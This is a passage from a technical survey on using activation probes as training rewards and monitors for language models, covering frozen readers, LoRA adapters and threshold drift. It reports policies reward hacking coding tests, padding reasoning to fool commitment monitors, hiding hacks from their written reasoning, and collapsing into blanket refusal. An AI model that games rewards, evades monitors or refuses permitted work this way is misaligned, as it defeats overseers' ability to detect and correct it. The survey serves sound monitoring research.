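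The network had stored the unwanted feature multiplied by a wanted one. Suppose $x_u$ and $x_c$ are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a hidden activation equals $q = x_u x_c$. Then $q$ averages zero whether $x_u$ is +1 or −1, so a linear probe on $q$ cannot predict $x_u$ better than chance. But a later layer that also has $x_c$ can recover $x_u$, because $q\,x_c = x_u x_c^2 = x_u$.

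ReLU layers already compute something close to such products. For inputs $a$ and $b$ that are not both zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ contains the term

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{ab}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

which has the sign of the product. The code is therefore present in weak form before any block, and training strengthens it and teaches the layer above to use it. This takes longer than rebuilding a linear direction, because at first no later layer makes use of the code. Frequent refitting keeps interrupting the linear route and gives the slower one time to develop. When the team removed the nonlinear layer above the block, the model could not use the code, and accuracy fell to chance.

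The exact refitting interval is not a reliable guide. The table's comparison used one seed, and in a similar network with five seeds, refitting every 20 steps was already enough to produce the nonlinear code.

These results give some support to Nanda's worry that repeated refitting could make a concept unreadable to linear probes. The language models have shown no sign of this so far. On the policies from the harmlessness experiment, including those trained much longer, a nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a refitted linear probe's, and the gain was similar in a model trained without any penalty on harm. The small network also faced a harsher condition, because the block removed every linear trace of the feature each time, while a probe penalty only discourages such traces.

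### What detaching and freezing each protect

On Countdown and in both harmlessness models, allowing gradients through the score caused most of the damage to the original probe. Detaching the score prevented most of that damage, and a frozen reader gave no measurable further protection. This is expected because the policy's own activations can change as freely with a frozen reader as with a detached live one.

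The benefit of freezing should show up in the score used for training, since detached live readers drifted in both Chen and Pan's image experiment and Wong and colleagues' coding runs. Fel and colleagues' live reader avoided drift in the harmlessness runs because the team recomputed its direction from labelled examples after every update. The frozen reader performed equally well without recomputation, which is a practical reason to prefer it where fresh labels are expensive or unreliable.

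Detaching also doesn't guarantee that the original probe will keep working. The probe in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* got worse even though training never used its score. Fel and colleagues' comparison used runs of 50 and 150 updates, which may have been too short for such drift to build up.

A probe can also fail because the policy's answers have changed. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues used simple probes that averaged the activations over the answer or read only the last token. The policy easily evaded them as its answers grew longer during training. A test that runs the same texts through each checkpoint, as was done on Countdown, would not detect this failure, and a frozen reader would not prevent it. Wong and colleagues instead gave the probe an attention step that picks out the suspicious part of an answer of any length.

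## What optimization can still exploit when the reader is frozen

A frozen reader stops the policy from earning reward by changing its own activations, but the policy still chooses the text. Since the frozen copy and the probe are both fixed, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has the same score $F(x, y)$ throughout training. Some texts score high because they are good, and others because of errors in the probe. Training makes both kinds more probable. A text that wrongly scores high at step 10 will still do so at step 1,000 unless developers refit the probe on new examples.

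Developers met this problem earlier with reward models, which also give fixed scores to text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's score with the curve

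$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Close to the start, a higher proxy score mostly means a better answer. Further away, the logarithm grows and the gains reverse.

The same thing can happen without any training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot-control model with fixed weights. The researchers scored candidate movements by internal features associated with success, and the robot carried out the best-scoring ones. These scored much higher than randomly chosen movements, but the robot completed only one of four tasks with either method. The model on its own completed all four. Four tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that selection alone can raise an internal score without improving the outcome.

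### An accurate probe that failed as a reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) recorded this divergence step by step as they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on an ordinary version of the Countdown puzzle with no forbidden file. A program scored each answer 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a well-formed wrong one and 0 for anything else.

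After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the checker's score, a linear probe fitted to the activation at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the next answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out problems. Using the probe to pick the best-scoring of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

They then used the probe's score as the entire reward. Run A started from the model that had supplied the probe's training examples, and run B started from an earlier version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

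| Step | A: probe | A: checker | A: KL | B: probe | B: checker | B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Both policies ended with nearly perfect probe scores and much worse arithmetic. On held-out problems, the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in run A and from 29.0% to 7.3% in run B.

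The probe had apparently learned to recognize a style of reasoning that often came with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" and "therefore". Before training on the probe, 15% of the answers contained at least three kinds, and answers with more kinds were more often correct, with a correlation of 0.32. After run B, every answer contained at least three kinds, and the correlation was 0.03. When the policy was asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

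AUROC before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will work as a reward. RLFR's reward probes had a lower AUROC, 0.88, yet the policy's corrections improved. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks text like that in the test set, but training moves the policy towards text that may be rare or absent there.

Yeung and Ramaswamy call the reader frozen, but their trainer reloaded it from the latest checkpoint each round, so this was not a clean test of a frozen reader. Changes in the activations could also have raised the score. The spread of stock phrases is good evidence that the text accounted for much of the rise. Scoring the final answers with the original model would measure the text's share.

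### Long runs with a frozen copy

In their harmlessness experiment, Fel and colleagues continued two frozen-reader runs well beyond the usual 50 updates, to 400 on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. Two of their measures still looked good at the end. Harmfulness on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.01 for both models, and the original probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama.

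The answers had become nearly useless. Replies to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralizing passages or strings of refusal phrases. The Mistral policy answered only 40% of safe prompts and the Llama policy only 58%, down from 98% before training. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, the Mistral policy wrote that it was not a lawyer and that it strongly condemned illegal activities. The Llama policy wrote legal and ethical phrases that did not form sentences.

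The reward explains much of this. All the training prompts were harmful and the probe supplied the entire reward, so only the KL penalty discouraged the policy from refusing everything. The replies may have grown longer because the probe-based penalty added up raw readings along the harm direction, which can be negative. If refusal phrases have negative readings, each extra one slightly increases the reward.

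A live reader with an attached score did worse. By update 1,000, the Mistral policy trained this way wrote little more than the letter "s". After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. The activations had also grown. Fel and colleagues excluded from the training loss any token whose activation was more than twice the usual size. Many tokens eventually crossed that limit, so the loss could be low because the penalty no longer applied to them. With a frozen reader, the policy could not lower its penalty this way, and the size of Llama's activations stayed within 3% of the original.

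Each long run used one seed, so the number of updates before the text broke down may vary with other seeds. McGrath reports that RLFR's policy also became incoherent with further training, which suggests that the problem is not specific to harmlessness.

### A probe that read the wrong position

A low score can also be meaningless from the start. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems. The reward depended on one visible test, which the model could pass by writing the expected output directly into its program. Two hidden tests per problem, which did not affect the reward, checked whether the program really worked.

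Before training, a linear probe for hacking had an AUROC of 0.775 on 256 stored answers when it read the activation at the end of the code. During training, however, the software added a fixed exchange in which the model answers "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully, and the probe read the last token of that exchange instead. Its score was about $10^{-9}$ from the first recorded step to the last. At the end of the three runs, 95% to 97% of answers passed the visible test and failed a hidden one, compared with 98% in a run with no monitor.

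The probe entered training both as a reward penalty and as an attached loss, but neither had any real effect. Subtracting $10^{-9}$ from a reward changes almost nothing. The attached loss vanished too, because a logistic probe turns its linear score $s$ into a probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, whose slope is

$$\frac{dq}{ds} = q(1-q) \approx 10^{-9}.$$

Freezing the reader would not have helped. Zhou and Tao used a live reader, and its score was already near zero at the first recorded step. At the start of training, the live policy and a frozen copy are the same network, so a frozen copy reading the same position would have started with the same useless score. Developers can catch this mistake before training by running known hacks and honest answers through the actual training software. If the probe scores both nearly the same, it cannot guide the policy.

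### The same low score with and without hacking

Zhou and Tao also tested two monitors that did respond to the text. Both measured early commitment, on the theory that a model that is going to copy the expected output has its answer before it reasons. Each monitor cut the reasoning short, had the policy complete the program four times from that point, and counted how often the result matched the original program. One monitor used five cutting points, and the other used one, a quarter of the way through the reasoning. The trainer penalized answers that showed commitment earlier than their group's average.

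| Monitor | Score at the end of training | Answers that hacked, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| Probe | about $10^{-9}$ | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Commitment, five cuts | median 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Commitment, one cut | median 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

The median commitment score was zero in all six runs, although the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. In one run, all 128 sampled responses began with a statement that the model would carefully read the test cases. Of the 120 responses that were hacks, 119 then copied the expected output. The filler delayed the answer until after the cutting points, so the monitor no longer counted it as early.

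The reader was the policy as it stood before each update, so it was not frozen in the sense used here. But a frozen copy would probably have been just as easy to fool, since generic filler gives any reader little information about the program that follows. Other researchers have found that policies can learn to evade monitors while keeping the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

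A related problem arises when training acts on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes how Google estimated the effect of such training by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

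If the run had begun with 1,000 hacks and the number had grown by the same 26%, the unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though both the total and the number of unmentioned hacks had increased.

The same pressure can arise with a frozen reader, because the policy controls its written reasoning. If the reader scores the reasoning as well as the answer, the policy can earn more reward by leaving out the incriminating parts. Developers can instead score only the final answer, but Zhou and Tao cite earlier work in which supervising outputs alone made a model's reasoning less revealing.

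### Limiting how far the policy can search

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. If training maximizes the average of $F$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original policy $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{F(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original policy writes a good answer, which scores 0.8, 20% of the time and an answer that fools the probe, which scores 1, 0.1% of the time. The rest of its answers are bad and score 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes about 100 good answers for every bad one and about 27 for every one that fools the probe. With $\beta = 0.02$, it writes about 110 answers that fool the probe for every good one. With $\beta = 1$, bad answers still outnumber good ones by about two to one. The penalty works well in this example only for a certain range of $\beta$, and developers usually do not know the numbers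 they would need to find that range.

Fel and colleagues' long runs collapsed even though a KL penalty was active throughout. They conclude that a KL or length constraint must still limit how far the policy optimizes the score. In these runs, that would have meant a stronger penalty or a separate limit on length. Similar KL divergences can also accompany very different drops in score. In the Stanford project, run A reached a KL of 0.10 at step 30, and its checker score had fallen from 0.57 to 0.53. Run B had a KL of 0.15 at step 20, and its score had already fallen by about a third.

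Developers can also limit the search for exploits by training on a fixed set of texts. Fel and colleagues tried this with DPO, using pairs of answers written by the original policy and ranked by a separate text judge. Because the pairs were fixed, training could not find new texts that the judge would rank too highly. The resulting models answered 92% (Mistral) and 98% (Llama) of safe prompts, but they were much more harmful than the policies trained with a frozen probe, scoring 0.38 and 0.52 on ClearHarm against 0.01 and 0.03.

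### Adding a second measure of quality

RLFR limited exploitation through text by giving no positive reward to unreadable or vague interventions. A second score like this blocks the exploits that developers anticipate. In the harmlessness runs, a second score could have rewarded answering safe prompts, which would have made constant refusal less rewarding.

Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying their probe's score by the checker's. A wrong answer gets at most 0.1 from the checker, so its total reward cannot exceed 0.1 even with a perfect probe score. The policy's first answers were correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training on the checker alone, though the gain was not statistically significant in their more cautious analysis. They also tried using the probe only to choose which four of eight answers to train on, while the checker supplied the reward.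 Accuracy was 59.8%, and the policy wrote about half as many answers per attempt.

Both methods need a reliable checker, and developers often want a probe because they have no such checker. A third proposal, which Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test, uses the probe only for the baseline that the trainer subtracts from each reward. This leaves the goal of training unchanged, so the policy gains nothing by fooling the probe, but the probe also cannot discourage unwanted behaviour.

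The rule for turning readings into rewards also matters. Fel and colleagues compared several ways of assigning a frozen reader's readings to individual tokens. When a token's penalty depended mainly on the next one or two tokens, the typical harmfulness score on requests with a compliant opening was 0.05 to 0.12. When it depended on about the next 100, the score was 0.33 to 0.47, apparently because this spread the penalty over the whole opening. Penalizing only new peaks in the reading made the Mistral policy refuse too much and taught the Llama policy almost nothing. A developer may therefore have to tune the reward even if the reader and probe are good.

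### Stopping early and testing behaviour separately

Stopping early can keep most of the benefit when the policy improves before it starts to exploit the score. In the harmlessness experiment, the frozen-reader checkpoints that Fel and colleagues selected within the first 50 updates already had a JailbreakBench score of 0.01 and still answered at least 80% of safe prompts. Over hundreds of further updates, the policies became no less harmful and lost much of their remaining usefulness.

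Early stopping cannot help if there is no useful improvement to keep. In run A of the Stanford project, the checker's score was never more than about 0.01 above its starting value at the reported steps, and in run B it had fallen sharply by step 20. Developers also cannot choose a stopping point from the probe alone, because its score rose smoothly through the collapse. Fel and colleagues' selection rule also required the policy to stay useful, because a policy that outputs nothing would have a perfect harmlessness score.

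Zhou and Tao recommend a behavioural test that is not part of the reward. In their experiment, only the hidden tests distinguished the runs with few hacks from those that hacked almost every time. Even so, a program with enough hard-coded answers could pass both hidden tests without solving the general problem. The behavioural test also has to cover what the monitor ignores. Fel and colleagues' longest runs would have passed a test that measured only harmfulness, and the failure could be seen only by counting unanswered safe prompts and reading the answers.

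## Whether a frozen base under trainable adapters keeps a probe valid

Training only LoRA adapters leaves the base model's weights frozen, but this doesn't keep a probe valid, as the failure of the fixed probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* showed. How much a probe degrades depends on what the adapters add to the activations and on where the probe reads them.

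### A rank-one adapter and one probe

Take a layer with the frozen matrix

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A harmful text enters this layer as $x = (2, 1)$ and a harmless one as $x = (1, 1)$. Without an adapter, their activations are $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$. The probe has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -3$, so it scores the harmful text 1 and the harmless one −1, both on the correct side of zero.

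A rank-one adapter consists of one column $B$ and one row $A$. It adds $BAx$ to the activation, which changes the probe score by

$$\Delta s = w^{\top}BAx = (w^{\top}B)(Ax).$$

Both factors are single numbers. $Ax$ measures how strongly the adapter responds to the text, and $w^{\top}B$ measures how much of the adapter's output lies along the probe's direction.

| Adapter | Harmful text: activation, score | Harmless text: activation, score | Effect on the probe |
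|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1), 1 | (2, 1), −1 | – |
| $B = (0, 5)$, $A = (1, 0)$ | (4, 11), 1 | (2, 6), −1 | None |
| $B = (-2, 0)$, $A = (0, 1)$ | (2, 1), −1 | (0, 1), −3 | Correct ranking, wrong cutoff |
| $B = (-3, 0)$, $A = (1, 0)$ | (−2, 1), −5 | (−1, 1), −4 | Reversed ranking |

The frozen matrix is the same in every row. The adapter that moves the activations furthest doesn't change the probe's score, because its output is perpendicular to $w$. An attached score would push $B$ directly against $w$. With a detached score or a frozen reader, $B$ changes only to improve the reward, and the probe degrades if the useful change lies along $w$.

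### Four places to read

A developer who trains adapters can attach a probe in four places.

| Where the probe reads | What the optimizer can change for a fixed text | What the reading contains |
|---|---|---|
| The base, with all adapters switched off | Nothing | The original model's representation of the text |
| The policy, below its lowest adapter | Nothing | The early part of the policy's computation, identical to the base's |
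| The policy, above at least one adapter | The activation | The policy's current representation of the text |
| An adapter's own output, or a trainable head | The entire reading | What training has added |

With the adapters off, the base is a frozen reader in the full sense, but it needs a second pass over each finished answer.

Reading below the lowest adapter avoids the second pass. The policy already computes these activations as it writes, and they exactly match the base's on the same text because no weights below that point have changed. Leaving the score attached to the computation graph would also be harmless here, because its gradient would reach no trainable weights. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, confirmed that a model with newly added, untrained adapters reproduced the base model's activations bit for bit at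 all 17 layers they checked. Once training starts, only activations below the lowest adapter are still guaranteed to match.

But a probe below the adapters misses everything the policy computes higher up. If training teaches the upper layers to plan a cheat, the probe gives the same reading as it would for an honest model given the same text. Developers also often put adapters in every layer, which leaves only the token embeddings below them. An embedding depends only on the token, not on its context, so a probe there would be little more than a word list. Shire and Kim chose the layer where each of their probes worked best, which was always between layers 12 and 18 in models with 28 to 42 layers. To read there safely, a developer would have to train without adapters in roughly the lower half of the network.

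Developers can log an adapter's output, $BAx$, to see where training is changing the model. At the lowest adapted layer, this output is exactly the difference between the policy's activation and the base's. At higher layers, it is only part of the difference because the adapter's input has also changed. Developers cannot fit a probe to these outputs before training, because $B$ starts at zero and so the outputs do too. The outputs also make a poor training signal, since the optimizer can shrink one adapter's output and make the same change through another adapter. A trainable head's score is an even worse signal, because the optimizer can change it without changing anything else.

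### How well probes survive ordinary fine-tuning

A probe that reads activations above the adapters is not guaranteed to stay valid, but it may do so in practice. Most of the evidence comes from probes that researchers fitted on one version of a model and applied unchanged to a later version, without using the probes' scores in training.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models, using 450 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos then tested each probe on two successors of its base model, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation (training on answers written by a stronger model) and the developer's own chat model.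 The angle in the table is how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned.

| Base model | AUROC on the base | On the distilled model | Angle | On the chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
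| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

Every direction turned, but no probe lost more than 0.011. If the safe and unsafe activations formed two equally round clouds and only the direction between them changed, a probe would keep $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. For the distilled models, that predicts 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to their weights. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them turned by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

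On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These probes were much weaker to begin with, at 0.67 to 0.84, so some of the probes that still worked were only mediocre detectors.

Tsatsos had also tried four checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, which is closer to how developers would use a training-time monitor. The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had barely changed either, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because such small changes could not test the probes. Reinforcement learning can degrade a probe more than this, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* shows.

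Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested a different kind of probe on two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B. They asked each base model for numbers that its chat version normally refuses to give, such as a country's average IQ, and fitted probes to predict the base model's answers from a neutral sentence about the country. They then applied those probes to the chat model and compared the predictions with the answers it gave when a jailbreak prompt got past its refusals. For many attributes, the transferred probes did about as well as probes fitted on the chat model itself. They often did much worse for political figures and invented names, though in many of these cases the chat model's own probes were poor too. The study measured success by correlation, which does not change if all the predictions shift by the same amount, so it would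 not detect that kind of calibration loss.

### When adapters make a probe fail

The direct test of a frozen base under adapters gave a less favourable result. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models for four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests a model should refuse. The probes read six layers. Duan then trained rank-16 adapters for general instruction following, safety, and removing personal information, and applied the old probes with the adapters active.

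The frozen base gave the probes little protection. In 43% of the 720 tests, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and in 14% it ended below 0.70. Storing the weights at lower precision without training them, which changes every weight slightly, caused a drop of at least 0.05 in only about 2% of tests.

The loss depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, including the changes of precision, 57% of the tests with personal-information probes showed a large drop, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Duan found more damage than Tsatsos, perhaps partly because Duan counted all six layers and read only the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best on the base model and averaged over the last eight tokens.

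The adapted model had usually kept the information the probe needed. In the 42 cases where Duan fitted a new probe to the adapted model, the new probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan could often repair the original probe without labels, by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the result. In a set of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that needed it. A developer could refit such a map at intervals during training if the base model remained available to supply the old activations.

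Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the map by changing the probe's inputs. They run a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors, through the model and describe each new text by the angles between its activations and the anchors'. These angles don't change if training rotates all activations together. The resulting probes held up better than standard ones after model updates, though the developer has to run the anchors through each new version. The method doesn't handle every change, since training can also move some texts' activations relative to others.

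### Why the threshold can fail while the ranking survives

Even when a probe's ranking holds, as it did in *Honesty Is a Race*, a fixed threshold can fail badly. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold fixed while the model changed. When they replaced Mistral-7B's base model with its official chat version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

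A modest shift in the scores is enough to push many more harmless prompts over the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. In the real models, the spread of the scores often changed too, and a shift alone explained only some of the cases.

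Scores can also fall. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the fixed threshold went from catching 74% of harmful prompts to catching 37%, while the AUROC barely changed (0.978 to 0.973). In 18 tests on released models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

Shire and Kim also trained adapters on Mistral-7B with three datasets. With Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the probe's false-alarm rate rose to at most about 1.6 times its target at any layer. With PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it reached 21 times the target after 25 steps. Longer runs on the safety data did less damage, so stopping early would not have protected the probe.

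The two factors in the rank-one example help explain the difference between the datasets. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average harmless activation at layer 12 had moved by 51 units, measured in standard deviations of the individual features. Only about 4% of that movement, or roughly 2 units, lay along the probe's direction, but that is still a large change for a threshold to tolerate. After 25 steps on Alpaca, the activation had moved by 29 units, but only about 0.1% of that, or roughly 0.04 units, lay along the probe's direction. A developer who measured only the total movement would have expected both probes to become unreliable.

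If the probe still ranks prompts correctly, resetting its threshold is a simple repair. In their first set of tests, Shire and Kim did this by scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with each updated model, which returned the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. A live monitor could do the same at intervals during training.

### What a frozen encoder protects in the vision experiments

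In some of their bird-classification experiments, Fel and colleagues trained only a readout on top of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. All seven of their reliance penalties brought accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background above 94%. The original direction still detected the background exactly as well as before training, because freezing the encoder kept each image's activations the same.

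When the team trained the encoder as well and applied the penalty to its last layer, the result depended on the type of penalty. Three types kept the original direction's AUROC near 1. The most accurate ones pushed it toward chance, and a new nonlinear probe at that layer failed too. Some of these penalties have the form

$$(g \cdot a)^2,$$

where $g$ is how much the output changes with the background and $a$ is how strongly the activation represents the background. With a frozen encoder, the optimizer can only reduce $g$, so the classifier learns to ignore the background. With a trainable encoder it can also reduce $a$, and the background disappears from the layer. Fel and colleagues could prevent this without freezing the encoder by blocking the gradient through $a$. Training the encoder was not always harmful, either: when they applied the penalties in the middle of the network, the original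 direction kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 with every type.

Freezing the encoder did not protect the probe from another group of methods. Projection, LEACE and the related method INLP remove the background from each activation before the readout receives it. They reached similar accuracy, but the original direction fell to near chance because the team read the activations after the removal step, when a linear probe could no longer detect the background. A developer who uses such a method with a frozen encoder has to attach the probe before that step.

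### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Adapters might still damage probes less than full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing the same probe's accuracy on matched adapter and full fine-tuning runs.

Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) comes closest to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They measured how far the average activation moved on a fixed set of texts, and how much of that movement lay along a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Full fine-tuning moved the average activation 154 units, and a rank-one adapter moved it 88. The movements along the direction were nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, at −16.1 for full fine-tuning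 and +15.1 for the adapter.

A fixed probe on this direction would therefore tend to give too many alarms with the adapter and too few with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt did not test a detector, so this is an inference, and it rests on measurements from one seed. On a second set of texts, the adapters also moved slightly in the negative direction, though less than full fine-tuning did. Despite this smaller movement, the chat model gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions in runs with a rank-32 adapter (3.4%) than after full fine-tuning (0.3%).

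Studies of other networks also suggest that training adapters usually changes a network less than full fine-tuning does. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) measured how widely an image model spreads its attention. In one comparison at the same learning rate, this spread fell by 20% in layer 12 with full fine-tuning and by 12% with LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that BERT, an older language model, forgot earlier tasks much less with LoRA, and attributed most of the benefit to the frozen base. Neither study tested a safety probe.

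The training data may matter more than the training method. Shire and Kim used the same base model and probe layer for Mistral's official chat version and for their own adapters. The share of harmful prompts scoring above the fixed threshold rose by 40 percentage points with the chat version, by 11 to 27 with the PKU-SafeRLHF adapters, and by only 3 or 4 with the Alpaca adapters. The chat version and the adapters differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of LoRA, but the two sets of adapters had identical settings and still differed by up to 24 points.

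### Merging the adapter into the base

After training, developers often add the adapter to the base weights so that the model runs without extra parts. In the rank-one example, merging the adapter that shifted both scores by −2 gives

$$W_0 + BA = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Merging an adapter into the base weights neither repairs nor further damages a probe, because the merged matrix computes the same activations as the separate base and adapter, apart from rounding. Duan confirmed this by testing each adapter both ways. Large drops in probe performance occurred in 43.3% of the tests with separate adapters and 43.2% with merged ones, almost always in the same tests.

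Merging removes the option of switching the adapter off. A developer can't recover the original weights from the merged matrix alone, because many pairs of a base and a rank-one adapter add up to the same matrix. A developer who kept $A$ and $B$ can subtract $BA$, but weights are usually stored at low precision, so rounding may prevent an exact recovery. Merging doesn't change the weights of layers below the lowest adapter.

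The risk is greater if a developer merges the adapter into the base during training and then continues with a new adapter. Switching off the new adapter restores the model as it was at the merge, including what the policy had learned by then. The weights of this base are fixed from that point on, but earlier training has changed them, so a probe fitted on the original model may be out of date. To keep the original base for monitoring, the developer has to save a copy of its weights before the first merge.

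## Who can tamper with a frozen monitor

A saved copy of the base model is safe from the optimizer, but a person with access to the files can still change, replace or ignore it. Whether a monitor resists tampering therefore depends on the party. A monitor resists a party if that party's access doesn't let it change the score of a given text or stop the monitor from running.

| Party | Can change the policy | Can change the reader or probe | Can switch the monitor off |
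|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's optimizer | Yes | No | No |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | Yes, through the training data | No | No |
| Someone who holds all the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the developer's own training run, the optimizer updates only the weights on its list, and a frozen reader's weights are not on it.

A fine-tuning service gives customers similarly limited access. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and runs it without handing over its weights. The provider can score the examples and the new model's answers with a frozen base model and a probe that the customer never sees.

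This does not make the service safe. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers can craft training data that passes a provider's moderation and still makes the model harmful. The provider therefore has to score the model's answers as well as the training data. Even then, a frozen base may misread an answer if fine-tuning has taught the model a code or jargon that the base never learned.

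Freezing a monitor gives no protection against someone who holds all the weights. Freezing is an instruction to the training software, and a person running their own software can ignore it. They can also run the policy without the monitor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external safeguards "trivial" for such users to disable, and reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards.

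The developer cannot correct this afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can no longer see how people use a model once its weights are public, and that a later fix reaches only those who choose to install it. A monitor released with the weights can still help a user who is willing to run it, since fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

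### Why a clean test may not survive the next update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's inputs and outputs alone, however thorough, can show a provider that it is safe to let customers fine-tune the model. Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still behave differently after the same training step.

The smallest example has two weights and computes $f(x) = w_2w_1x$. One network has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, and the other has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both compute $f(x) = x$. We then train each network for one step on the input 1 with the target 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1.

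| | Weights before | Output for input 1 | Weights after | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
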